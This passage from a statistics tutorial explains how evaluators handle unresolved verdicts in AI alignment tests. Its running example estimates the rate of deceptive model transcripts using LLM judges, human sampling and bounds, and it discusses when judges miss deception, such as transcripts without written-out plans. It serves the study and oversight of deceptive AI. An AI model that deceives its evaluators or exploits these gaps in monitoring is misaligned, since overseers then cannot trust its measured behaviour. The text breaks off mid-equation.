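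Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs that missing answers were a problem in a study of palm prints, which had released more data. Examiners who worked outside the United States made a disproportionate share of the errors. They were 19% of the examiners but 29% of those who left more than half their items blank. If there were no connection, a difference at least that large would turn up about 5% of the time. Examiners at unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other characteristics linked to errors showed no connection with blanks. Khan and Carriquiry take this as evidence that the missing answers are not ignorable. The evidence is suggestive, but the pattern is also compatible with answers that are missing at random after adjusting for an examiner's employer, which a researcher could in principle do.

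To show how much the gap could matter, they simulated a study of 173 examiners, ten of them very prone to error, with 17.9% of the responses missing. In one simulated dataset, an examiner who would have made an error had an 87% chance of leaving the item blank. The remaining responses gave a false-positive rate of 0.7%, the same as in the FBI study, while the full set of responses gave 3.6%. The bias formula implies that about 17% of the missing responses were errors, compared with 0.7% of the rest.

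Khan and Carriquiry say that their simulation doesn't estimate the true error rate of firearms examiners. In the part of the data that the FBI researchers released, every false positive came from an examiner with no missing responses, which doesn't fit the simulation. But the simulation does show that a reported rate of 0.7% is compatible with a true rate five times as high, and readers who don't know which items were missing can't tell whether the true rate is that high.

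### Checking only the suspicious cases

Medical researchers call another version of this problem verification bias. To find out how well a cheap test detects a disease, they need a definitive diagnosis for each patient, which might require a biopsy. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive test. If the researchers leave out patients who didn't have a biopsy, they usually overestimate the test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects. Begg and Greenes described a correction in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*.

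An evaluator can make the same mistake when checking a judge. For example, a judge might read 1,000 transcripts and flag 100 as deceptive. People might then read all the flagged transcripts but only a random 90 of the other 900.

| Judge's verdict | Transcripts | Read by people | Deceptive among those read | Estimated total deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

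Among the transcripts that people read, the judge caught 60 of the 63 deceptive ones, a sensitivity of 95%. But people read only a tenth of the transcripts the judge didn't flag and found 3 deceptive ones, so the judge probably missed about 30 in total. The corrected sensitivity is 60 out of 90, or 67%. For honest transcripts, the uncorrected figure is too low. The judge cleared 87 of the 127 that people read, or 69%, while the corrected figure is 870 of 910, or 96%. The overall deception rate changes by a larger factor, from 63 in 190 (33%) to 90 in 1,000 (9%).

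Begg and Greenes's correction is a form of stratification, with the test result defining the groups. In general terms, if *F* is the share of items that the test flags, *a* the share of flagged items that are truly positive and *b* the same share for unflagged items, then

sensitivity = *a* × *F* / (*a* × *F* + *b* × (1 − *F*)).

The evaluator knows *F* for the whole set and can estimate *a* and *b* from the items people checked. The correction works if people choose what to check based only on the flag, or on other things the evaluator has recorded and adjusted for. A random sample guarantees this. If people pick unflagged transcripts that look suspicious to them, *b* will probably come out too high and the judge will seem worse than it is. If they skip long and confusing transcripts, the judge may seem better than it is.

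The corrected figure can also be imprecise. In the example, it rests on the 3 deceptive transcripts that people found out of 90. If they had found 1, the estimated sensitivity would be 86%, and if they had found 6, it would be 50%. A more precise estimate requires people to read more of the transcripts that the judge cleared. If people read none of those, they can still find the judge's false alarms, but the evaluator can't estimate *b* and so can't calculate how much deception the judge missed.

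## Filling in missing verdicts

An evaluator can impute verdicts for unresolved items instead of leaving them out. Statistical models and judges can help only with items that have a true answer, so we again assume that all 40 unresolved transcripts in the deception test have one.

### Fixed rules

The simplest method gives every missing answer the same mark. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japan's licensing exams for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions. They counted every non-answer as wrong, including refusals, unreadable replies, software errors and lost results. They reasoned that a model shouldn't be able to raise its score by declining hard questions, and that a licensing exam measures whether answers are correct. However, they left out 93 questions for which the Japanese health ministry had published no usable official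 answer.

Giving no marks for a blank answer is part of how an exam score is defined, so there is no hidden mark to guess, even if the candidate knew the answer. The same rule becomes a guess when the score is supposed to describe something that a blank leaves open, such as what the model knows. To tell which case applies, an evaluator can ask whether learning more would change the mark. For example, learning that a model believed its false figure would change a verdict of "deceptive", so counting all 40 unresolved transcripts as deceptive means guessing what the model believed in each one.

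Xun and colleagues encountered this difference in a second experiment. They removed the images from the 2,579 questions that had them and measured how far each model's accuracy fell. Two OpenAI models often refused to answer without the image, so the result depended on how the researchers treated refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Benefit of images, GPT-5 | Benefit of images, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
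| Count them as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Leave those questions out | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Fill them in with the accuracy of forced guesses | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

GPT-5 mini refused 20.3% of the questions and GPT-5 refused 11.2%. Xun and colleagues sent 746 refused questions back with an instruction to guess. Both models got about 25% right, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The researchers kept the first row as their main result, for consistency with the other models, but they think the other two rows better describe how much the models use images.

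The third row seems the best of the three for that purpose, because the models refused the questions on which they most needed the image. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini got about 66% of its refused questions right when it could see the image, about 41 points better than its forced guesses. The benefit was only 12 points on the questions it didn't refuse, so leaving out the refused questions hides much of the effect. The imputation also has unusually good support, because the researchers could measure what the models would have scored. The evaluator of the deception test has no such measurement for the 40 unresolved transcripts.

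### Imputing many times

Without such a measurement, an evaluator might fill each gap with the average of the resolved items. In the deception test, this counts each of the 40 unresolved transcripts as 0.0625 of a deceptive one, which adds 2.5 to the count. The rate is then 12.5/200, or 6.25%, the same as when the unresolved transcripts are excluded. But a program that treats all 200 verdicts as real will report a standard error of 1.7 percentage points instead of the 1.9 given by the 160 real verdicts, making the result look more precise without any new information.

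Rubin's solution was *multiple imputation*, which fills in the gaps several times with different plausible verdicts and uses the disagreement between the results to measure the added uncertainty. Recall the version of the test in which all 40 unresolved transcripts are long, and 9 of the 60 resolved long transcripts are deceptive. The evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts verdicts from observed features. Here it simply estimates a deception rate of 15% for long transcripts.
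2. Draw a plausible value for that rate, because 60 transcripts don't determine it exactly. One draw might be 12% and the next 19%.
3. Use the drawn rate to give each of the 40 transcripts a random verdict, then calculate the deception rate over all 200 and its standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *m* times and combine the results.

The combined estimate is the average of the *m* rates. Its variance, which Groothuis-Oudshoorn, van Buuren and Volker trace in their software documentation to a formula in Rubin's 1987 book, is

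*T* = *U* + *B* + *B*/*m*.

*U* is the average of the squared standard errors, so it measures sampling uncertainty. *B* is the variance between the *m* rates, so it measures uncertainty about the missing verdicts. The last term allows for the limited number of repetitions. The mice-py software guide *Rubin’s Rules* warns that simply averaging the estimates ignores the uncertainty from imputation.

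Suppose five repetitions produce 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10 deceptive transcripts among the 40. The overall rates are then 6%, 7.5%, 8%, 8.5% and 10%, and average 8%. In squared percentage points, *U* is 3.67 and *B* is 2.13, so *T* is 3.67 + 2.13 + 0.43, or about 6.2. The standard error is the square root of *T*, about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the evaluator ignored *B*.

This calculation treats the 200 scenarios as a sample from a larger set. If the evaluator only wants the rate in these 200, the sampling uncertainty in *U* is irrelevant. *Pooling multiple imputations when the sample happens to be the population* (Vink and van Buuren, 2014) simplifies the formula for such cases. It keeps only the uncertainty from the missing verdicts, so the variance is *B* + *B*/*m* and the standard error is 1.6 points.

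The usual form of multiple imputation requires verdicts to be missing at random, because the model in the first step learns only from resolved transcripts. It therefore has the same weakness as stratifying by length, which also gave 8%. More repetitions don't fix this weakness, and it can't be detected from *B*, which measures only how much the model's predictions vary.

An evaluator who suspects that deceptive transcripts are harder to resolve can include that in the imputation, for example by assuming that the odds of deception are *k* times as high among the unresolved long transcripts as among the resolved ones. The estimate reaches the 10% limit when *k* is about 1.9, but the 160 verdicts contain no information about *k*.

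### Using other models' results

When many models have taken the same test, an evaluator can also use the pattern of all their results. A model that gets most hard questions right would probably have got a missing easy one right too. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, turns this into a formula. In the version that Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, used, the probability of a correct answer is

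1 / (1 + e^−(discrimination × ability + easiness)).

Each model has an ability, and each question has an easiness and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software estimates all three from the available verdicts, and a formula then uses these estimates to predict the missing ones.

Qu and colleagues tested several programs on simulated results, typically for 1,000 models and 1,000 questions, where they knew the true abilities. They removed answers in three ways. The first made every answer equally likely to disappear. The second made answers more likely to disappear in the later rows and columns of the table, so the cause was visible. In the third, which is missing not at random, they picked questions by chance and removed every wrong answer to them, to imitate questions that set off a model's safety mechanisms.

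In the first two cases, most of the programs gave similar results, which got worse as more answers were missing. In the third, a standard program called mirt consistently failed to produce an estimate, while Qu and colleagues' method still ranked the models well. They report that their method also recovered the underlying scores accurately.

This is encouraging for rankings but is little help in filling in individual verdicts. In the third case, the simulation removed wrong answers only from the chosen questions, so the other questions could still show which models were stronger. On a chosen question, every remaining answer is correct, and those answers don't indicate that all the missing ones were wrong. Missing answers might distort the ranking more if models differed in how often their wrong answers disappeared. The method also can't help an evaluator who has 200 transcripts from a single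 model, because it relies on comparisons between models.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

A judge can read each unresolved transcript and give a verdict based on its contents. Suppose the judge flags 10 of the 40 as deceptive. If we take the verdicts at face value, the deception rate is (10 + 10)/200, or 10%, and the model fails. But some of the flags may be false alarms, and the judge may have missed some deception.

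If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the overall count can be corrected even though nobody knows which verdicts are wrong. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity, the share of honest transcripts it clears. If *p*₀ is the true deception rate among the unresolved transcripts, the share that the judge flags, on average, is

*w* = *s* × *p*₀ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*₀).

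Solving for *p*₀ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*p*₀ = (*w* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

This is the formula applied earlier to AISI's cheating rates, written with specificity instead of the false-alarm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is when the measurements contain errors. With *w* = 0.25, *s* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9, *p*₀ is 0.15/0.7, or 21.4%. That is about 8.6 of the 40 transcripts, so the overall rate is 9.3% and the model passes.

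The correction matters most when the behaviour is rare. If only 2% of a large set of transcripts were deceptive, this judge would flag 11.4% of them, and most of the flags would be false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the bias changes direction. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overestimates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

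The evaluator has to estimate *s* and *c* from transcripts whose true verdicts people know, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use the approximate variance

[*w*(1 − *w*)/*n* + (1 − *p*₀)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*₀² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of transcripts the judge reads, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of known honest and known deceptive ones. With 100 of each, the standard error of *p*₀ in the example is about 10 points. That translates into about 2 points on the overall rate, so a corrected estimate of 9.3% is little evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

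In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues' corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never did. But the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on real comparisons between chatbots, with about a tenth of the human votes used for calibration.

It may even be better to use the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared reporting the result from a random sample of human-labelled answers with using the same number of labels to correct a judge that had scored an unlimited number of answers. In the chatbot comparisons, human labels alone gave lower variance than correcting any of the seven judges tested. The paper's formula implies that with many labels, a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity only helps if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. Many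 alignment evaluations test for behaviour that occurs less than about 6% of the time.

The formula divides by *s* + *c* − 1, known as Youden's *J*, so any error in the numerator grows by a factor of 1/*J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured *J* for a judge that graded two small models' answers to the same exam questions. On mathematics, *J* was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. On biology, it was 0.18 for one and 0.53 for the other. Reusing the judge's error rates from one model for the other would therefore have given badly wrong results on biology. In Fiedler's case study, sharing error rates in this way produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

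### Correcting a judge with a random sample

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the need for separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The judge marks every item, people find the true verdict for a random sample, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between the two:

estimate = judge's rate on all items + (true rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample).

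Suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the 40 unresolved transcripts at random and investigates each until it has a verdict. The judge flagged 6 of the 20. The evaluator confirms 4 of those flags and finds one deceptive transcript that the judge missed, so 5 of the 20 are deceptive. Using the sample alone, the evaluator would estimate that 25% of the 40, or 10 transcripts, are deceptive, which gives an overall rate of 10%. But the judge flagged 30% of the sample and only 25% of all 40. Adjusting for this difference lowers the estimate for the 40 to 25% + (25% − 30%) = 20%, or 8 transcripts, and the overall rate to 9%.

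The judge was wrong about 3 of the 20, so it reduces the standard error of the rate among the 40 only slightly, from about 7.0 points to 6.2. Half the transcripts still have no confirmed verdict, and neither method can show whether the model is above or below the limit. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ chosen to reduce the variance. When λ is 0, the judge has no effect on the estimate.

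A badly biased LLM judge is still usable if a sample of human ratings reveals its bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a constructed case in which a student tests whether a plain-writing feature improves an assistant's answers. The judge prefers long answers and the feature makes them shorter, so the judge's scores show no measurable benefit. Correcting the scores with human ratings shows that the feature helps. This correction requires accurate ratings of a random sample of answers.

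Lee and colleagues show why the choice of labelled set matters. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that *s* and *c* are the same in the labelled set and the test. Prediction-powered inference instead assumes that the average difference between the true verdict and the judge's is the same in both. Suppose the evaluator labels 50 deceptive and 50 honest transcripts, and the judge, with the same *s* and *c* as before, flags 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. The judge has flagged 45 transcripts when 50 are deceptive, so prediction-powered inference would add 5 percentage points to the judge's rate on the unresolved transcripts. That gives 30% for those transcripts and 11% overall, compared with 9.3% overall from Rogan–Gladen. If *s* and *c* hold, 30% is too high, because the proportion of deceptive transcripts is much higher in the labelled set than in the test.

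The advantage reverses if the unresolved transcripts are harder for the judge than the labelled ones. Then *s* and *c* are wrong, and so is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, whereas a random sample of the unresolved transcripts includes the judge's mistakes on them. But people have already failed to resolve these transcripts once. If a longer investigation settles only 14 of the 20, those 14 are probably the easier ones, and the sample itself now has missing data.

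### Several judges and no true labels

If nobody can supply true verdicts, an evaluator might ask several judges and compare their answers. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each judge's errors from these answers. Their method treats the true verdict as a hidden category and gives each judge a table of error probabilities. When there are two possible verdicts, the table reduces to a sensitivity and a specificity.

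The calculation starts with a provisional verdict for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates as if those verdicts were correct. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each verdict, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

An evaluator can estimate how accurate independent judges are from their votes alone, because they agree more often when they are accurate. Three judges giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the deception rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The frequencies are generally enough to determine the unknowns if the evaluator also assumes that the judges do better than chance. Two judges are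 not enough, because their votes provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

The crucial assumption is that the judges' mistakes are independent once the true verdict is fixed. Suppose 20% of transcripts are deceptive, which gives prior odds of 0.25. Each of three judges has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so each is eight times as likely to flag a deceptive transcript as an honest one. If the judges are independent, three flags multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8, which raises the probability of deception to 99%. If the judges always agree because they are nearly the same model, the second and third flags add no information and the probability is 67%.

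Language models are unlikely to be independent judges because they share training data, model families and later training (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect on tests such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Even the best judges from seven different model families were together worth only about two independent votes. On one of the four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method did worse than a simple majority vote. On the other three, the best single judge beat every method of combining the judges' votes, but an evaluator without true labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

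The method also assumes that items fall into distinct categories. *AGORA* (2026) notes that such a model is wrong when the underlying quality varies continuously. This may well be the case for some judgements about deception, if a reply can be more or less misleading.

### What the votes can show without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider judges whose mistakes may depend on each other in any way. In that case, an evaluator cannot learn anything from the votes alone about how common the behaviour is, because any rate from 0 to 1 fits any set of votes.

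Their proof is short. Let *p*(*v*) be the frequency of a voting pattern *v*, such as "first two judges flag, third clears". It is a mixture of the pattern's frequency among honest transcripts, *q*₀(*v*), and among deceptive ones, *q*₁(*v*). If θ is the share of deceptive transcripts, then

*p*(*v*) = (1 − θ) × *q*₀(*v*) + θ × *q*₁(*v*).

Suppose the judges vote the same way whether a transcript is honest or deceptive. Then *q*₀ and *q*₁ both equal *p*, and the equation holds for every θ. For example, five judges might flag the same 10 of the 40 transcripts. Their votes would be identical whether they had all recognised deception or had all reacted to confident wording that has nothing to do with it.

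It isn't enough to assume that deceptive transcripts get at least as many flags on average as honest ones, because the averages could still be equal, which would make the judges uninformative. Collecting more transcripts doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that if uninformative judges remain possible, any method that guarantees a valid 95% confidence interval must return the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

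The evaluator can learn something by assuming a minimum accuracy. Suppose that the judge's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity is at least *b*. It flags a share *w* of the transcripts. Since it flags at least a share *a* of the deceptive ones,

*w* ≥ *a* × θ, so θ ≤ *w*/*a*.

The judge can flag at most all of the deceptive transcripts and a share 1 − *b* of the honest ones. Therefore

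*w* ≤ θ + (1 − *b*)(1 − θ), so θ ≥ (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b*.

The evaluator replaces a limit below 0 with 0 and a limit above 1 with 1. At the upper limit, the judge raises no false alarms and misses as much deception as the assumption allows. At the lower limit, it misses no deception and raises as many false alarms as the assumption allows. For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that narrowing the range between these limits requires further assumptions.

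In the deception test, the judge flags 10 of the 40 unresolved transcripts, so *w* is 0.25. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9, the lower limit is 0.15/0.9, or 16.7%, and the upper limit is 0.25/0.8, or 31.25%. This means 6.7 to 12.5 of the 40 transcripts are deceptive. Adding the 10 the evaluator had already found gives an overall rate between 8.3% and 11.25%. This range is much narrower than the 5% to 25% possible without a judge, but it still includes the 10% limit. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of 9.3% lies inside the range because it assumes the sensitivity and specificity are exactly 0.8 and 0.9.

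| Transcripts flagged out of 40 | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.7% | 9.4% | Pass |
| 10 | 8.3% | 11.25% | Undecided |
| 13 | 10% | 13.1% | Fail |

So the same judge could have decided the result if it had flagged fewer or more transcripts. With exactly 10 flags, even a much better judge would leave the result undecided, unless its specificity were known to be perfect. These figures also assume that *a* and *b* hold for these 40 transcripts. A judge that catches 80% of deception in the long run might catch only 6 of 10 deceptive transcripts by chance.

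Chen and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 text responses that experts had checked for toxicity. The experts found 65% of them toxic. Three language models had also labelled each response.

| Judge | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
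| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true rate must lie in all three ranges, but GPT-4's range falls entirely within the other two, so the two weaker judges did not narrow it further here. If the researchers had stored only the number of flags for each response, without recording which judge gave them, the range would have widened to 34.8% to 73.1%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each judge's votes.

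The sensitivities and specificities in the table are estimates, so treating them as guaranteed minimums is too optimistic. Chen and colleagues replaced them with lower confidence limits, chosen so that all six would hold simultaneously with 95% probability. This widened the range modestly, to between 46.8% and 74.4%. They also recommend estimating the limits on items other than the ones being scored.

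The judge's sensitivity would be harder to establish in the deception test because the evaluator had identified only 10 deceptive transcripts. Even if the judge flagged all 10, the 95% lower limit for its sensitivity would be only 0.74. To support the assumed sensitivity of 0.8, the judge would have to flag, for example, 45 of 50 known deceptive transcripts.

### Why clear items are a poor guide to unclear ones

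A larger sample of clear transcripts still might not give the right *a* and *b*. The evaluator needs the judge's error rates on the unresolved transcripts, and those are unresolved because they lack the evidence that makes a verdict easy. If the evaluator recognised the 10 deceptive transcripts from plans the model wrote out, the judge could too. An unresolved transcript has no such plan, so the judge will probably miss more deception. It may also raise more false alarms, because an honest mistake about a figure can look just like a lie.

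Fiedler's results show that a judge's accuracy can differ greatly between two models answering the same questions. It can also change with the judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers the same and varied the examples of correct and incorrect answers in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were correct, the judge accepted many more answers, which raised the answers' measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark. A majority of incorrect examples had no comparable effect. The paper recommends checking a judge against people on each set of items the judge will mark.

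The range for the deception rate is sensitive to such changes. If we know only that the judge's sensitivity on the unresolved transcripts is at least 0.5 and its specificity at least 0.7, the overall rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If *a* is no higher than *w* and *b* is no higher than 1 − *w*, the judge's verdicts don't narrow the range.

An evaluator can get more relevant error rates by editing resolved transcripts to resemble the unresolved ones. For example, they could delete the written plans from the 10 deceptive transcripts and see how many the judge still flags. If it flags 5, the 95% lower limit for its sensitivity is 0.22, and the highest possible deception rate returns to 25%. Even that sensitivity might be too high, because a model that writes down its plan may also be less careful about the rest of what it says.

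## Reporting a range instead of a single score

To fill in verdicts for the 40 unresolved transcripts, an evaluator has to assume something about them, for example that they resemble the resolved ones. Without such an assumption, an evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest deception rates that fit the 160 known verdicts, and report both. We continue to assume that each of the 40 has a true answer, except where we discuss indeterminate items.

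### Worst-case bounds

The true deception rate, as before, is *r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *p*₀. The evaluator knows the resolved share, *r* (0.8), and the rate among the resolved transcripts, *p*₁ (6.25%). The rate among the unresolved ones, *p*₀, is unknown, but it is a proportion, so it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives

*r* × *p*₁ ≤ true rate ≤ *r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*),

which is 5% to 25% in the deception test. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such ranges in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the range in the same way and recommends it as a starting point, because it requires no belief about why data are missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls the two ends worst-case bounds.

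The width of the range is 1 − *r*, the unresolved share. Here it is 20 points, and it would be even if the evaluator had found no deception. With a 10% limit and 200 transcripts, the model certainly passes if the known deceptive and unresolved transcripts total fewer than 20, and certainly fails if the known deceptive ones reach 20. The evaluator found 10 deceptive transcripts, so the model would certainly have passed only if at most 9 were unresolved.

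The method works only for a score with a lowest and a highest possible value. If the evaluator measured how much money an agent lost in each run, and the losses had no limit, a single missing run would leave the average loss without an upper bound.

### Why more transcripts don't narrow the range

Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from seeing only a sample and shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with an unlimited sample. Missing verdicts cause an identification problem because a larger test of the same kind produces more unresolved transcripts along with the resolved ones, so only better data can help.

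If the 200 scenarios are a random sample from a larger set, both ends of the range are estimates. The lower end is the share of transcripts known to be deceptive, 10/200, with a standard error of 1.54 percentage points. The upper end is 50/200, with a standard error of 3.06 points. Extending each end outward by 1.96 standard errors, as in an ordinary 95% interval, gives a range of 2.0% to 31.0%.

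That is wider than it needs to be, as Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out. The wider interval has a 95% chance of containing the *whole* range from the lower bound to the upper bound. The evaluator usually wants an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true rate, which is a single number and can't be close to both ends of a wide range. If it is 25%, the interval will miss it only when the upper end comes out too low, so the whole 5% allowance for error can go on that side. The same is true at the lower end. The multiplier therefore falls to 1.645, and the interval is

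5% − 1.645 × 1.54% = 2.5% to 25% + 1.645 × 3.06% = 30.0%.

Larger tests with the same proportions show how the two kinds of uncertainty behave.

| Scenarios | Unresolved | Range due to missing verdicts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 5% to 25% | 2.5% to 30.0% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 5% to 25% | 4.2% to 26.6% |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 5% to 25% | 4.7% to 25.5% |

A hundred times as many scenarios removes most of the sampling error and leaves the 20-point gap as it was.

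The smaller multiplier makes the interval too short when very few verdicts are missing. An evaluator with every verdict would use 1.96, so switching to 1.645 when one verdict went missing would shorten the interval, as if losing data had added information. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier rise from 1.645 towards 1.96 as the range narrows. If only 2 of the 200 transcripts were unresolved, it would be about 1.75. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result depends on an unstated assumption that the width of the range can be estimated unusually precisely when it is close to zero. The assumption holds for the deception test, because an estimate of the share of missing verdicts becomes more precise as that share approaches zero.

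*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses the same interval to study how conferences assign papers to reviewers. It gives every unknown outcome the lowest possible score to get one end and the highest to get the other, then extends both ends to account for sampling error.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

An evaluator who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the unresolved transcripts. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", so it helps to add assumptions one at a time, starting with the easiest to accept.

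| Assumption about the 40 unresolved transcripts | Their deception rate | Overall rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 5% to 25% | Undecided |
| Deception is at least as common as in the resolved ones | 6.25% to 100% | 6.25% to 25% | Undecided |
| In addition, no more than half are deceptive | 6.25% to 50% | 6.25% to 15% | Undecided |
| In addition, deception is at most three times as common as in the resolved ones | 6.25% to 18.75% | 6.25% to 8.75% | Pass |
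| Deception is exactly as common as in the resolved ones | 6.25% | 6.25% | Pass |

Most people would probably accept the assumption in the second row, because a model that deceives well leaves little evidence, but this assumption only raises the lower end of the range. The model can pass only if the evaluator caps the rate among the unresolved transcripts, and a cap of three times the resolved rate needs a justification. Excluding the unresolved transcripts, as in the last row, requires an assumption so strong that the range shrinks to a point. Assuming a minimum accuracy for a judge also narrows the range, to between 8.3% and 11.25% in the earlier example. Similarly, the limit on how much ability a model could be hiding depended on an assumed minimum success rate for elicitation.

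Sometimes the evaluator knows that some verdicts are missing for a harmless reason. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) works out ranges for data in which some values are missing for reasons connected with the outcome, others are not, and nobody can tell which are which. Suppose a network fault that struck at random accounts for at least 24 of the 40 missing verdicts. The evaluator can leave those 24 out without bias, so at most 16 suspicious ones remain. The range is then 10/176 to 26/176, or 5.7% to 14.8%. The evaluator needs to know how many verdicts the fault removed, but not which ones.

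The evaluator can also design the test to make an assumption more credible. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records put patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If all three treat similar patients, the chance of survival must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Similarly, an evaluator could divide the 200 transcripts at random between two reviewers. If one finds 8 deceptive transcripts and leaves 30 unresolved, the range is 8% to 38%. If the other finds 2 and leaves 10, the range is 2% to 12%. The totals are still 10 and 40, but the ranges overlap only between 8% and 12%.

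This overlap is unreliable with only 100 transcripts each, because the true rates in the two halves could easily differ by four points by chance. It would be more reliable with thousands, provided that the reviewers' definite verdicts are right. If the two ranges didn't overlap at all in a test that large, at least one reviewer must have made mistakes or applied a different standard.

### How different the unresolved transcripts would have to be

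Instead of defending one cap, the evaluator can treat the difference between the two groups as an adjustable number and see how the score changes with it. Statisticians call this a *pattern-mixture model*, because it treats the full set of results as a mixture of observed and missing ones, each with its own rate. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by an American scientific advisory body, recommends expressing the difference for yes-or-no outcomes as a gap in log odds:

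log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) = log(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) + Δ.

Measuring the gap in log odds keeps *p*₀ between 0 and 1 however large the gap is. If Δ is 0, the unresolved transcripts have the same rate of deception as the resolved ones. Each other value is a different assumption about the missing verdicts, and the data can't test any of them. Δ is easier to interpret as *k* = *e*^Δ, which is the odds of deception among the unresolved transcripts divided by the odds among the resolved ones. The odds among the resolved ones are 10 to 150, or 1 to 15, so *p*₀ is *k*/(15 + *k*).

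| *k* | Deception rate among the 40 | Expected number deceptive | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 2.5 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 4.7 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 6.7 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 25% | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 16 | 13% |

The result changes at *k* = 5, the *tipping point*. For the model to fail, 10 of the 40 unresolved transcripts (25%) would have to be deceptive, which is four times the rate among the resolved transcripts and five times the odds. Nobody knows what the 40 transcripts contain, so the question becomes whether they could plausibly be that different from the others.

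The tipping point depends on which resolved transcripts the evaluator compares the unresolved ones with. When all the unresolved transcripts were long, the tipping point was only about 1.9 compared with resolved long transcripts, because length already explains much of the fivefold difference. An evaluator who reported the fivefold figure without mentioning length would make the pass look safer than it is.

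Allowing for sampling error also lowers the tipping point. Suppose the 200 scenarios are a sample and the evaluator wants the upper 95% limit, calculated with the 1.645 multiplier, to be below 10%. Then about 5 deceptive transcripts among the 40 would prevent a pass. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives tipping points with and without allowing for sampling error, using invented data on patients' own reports of their health. The estimated benefit of a treatment disappeared when the assumed gap reached 7.2 points on the questionnaire, but the confidence interval already included no benefit at 4.7 points.

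A comparison between two models has a separate gap for each. Suppose a second model produces 20 deceptive transcripts, 160 honest ones and 20 unresolved ones, so its rate is between 10% and 20%. It looks worse than the first model, but the difference could be anything from 15 points worse to 15 points better. The two models are equally deceptive if

10 + 40*a* = 20 + 20*b*,

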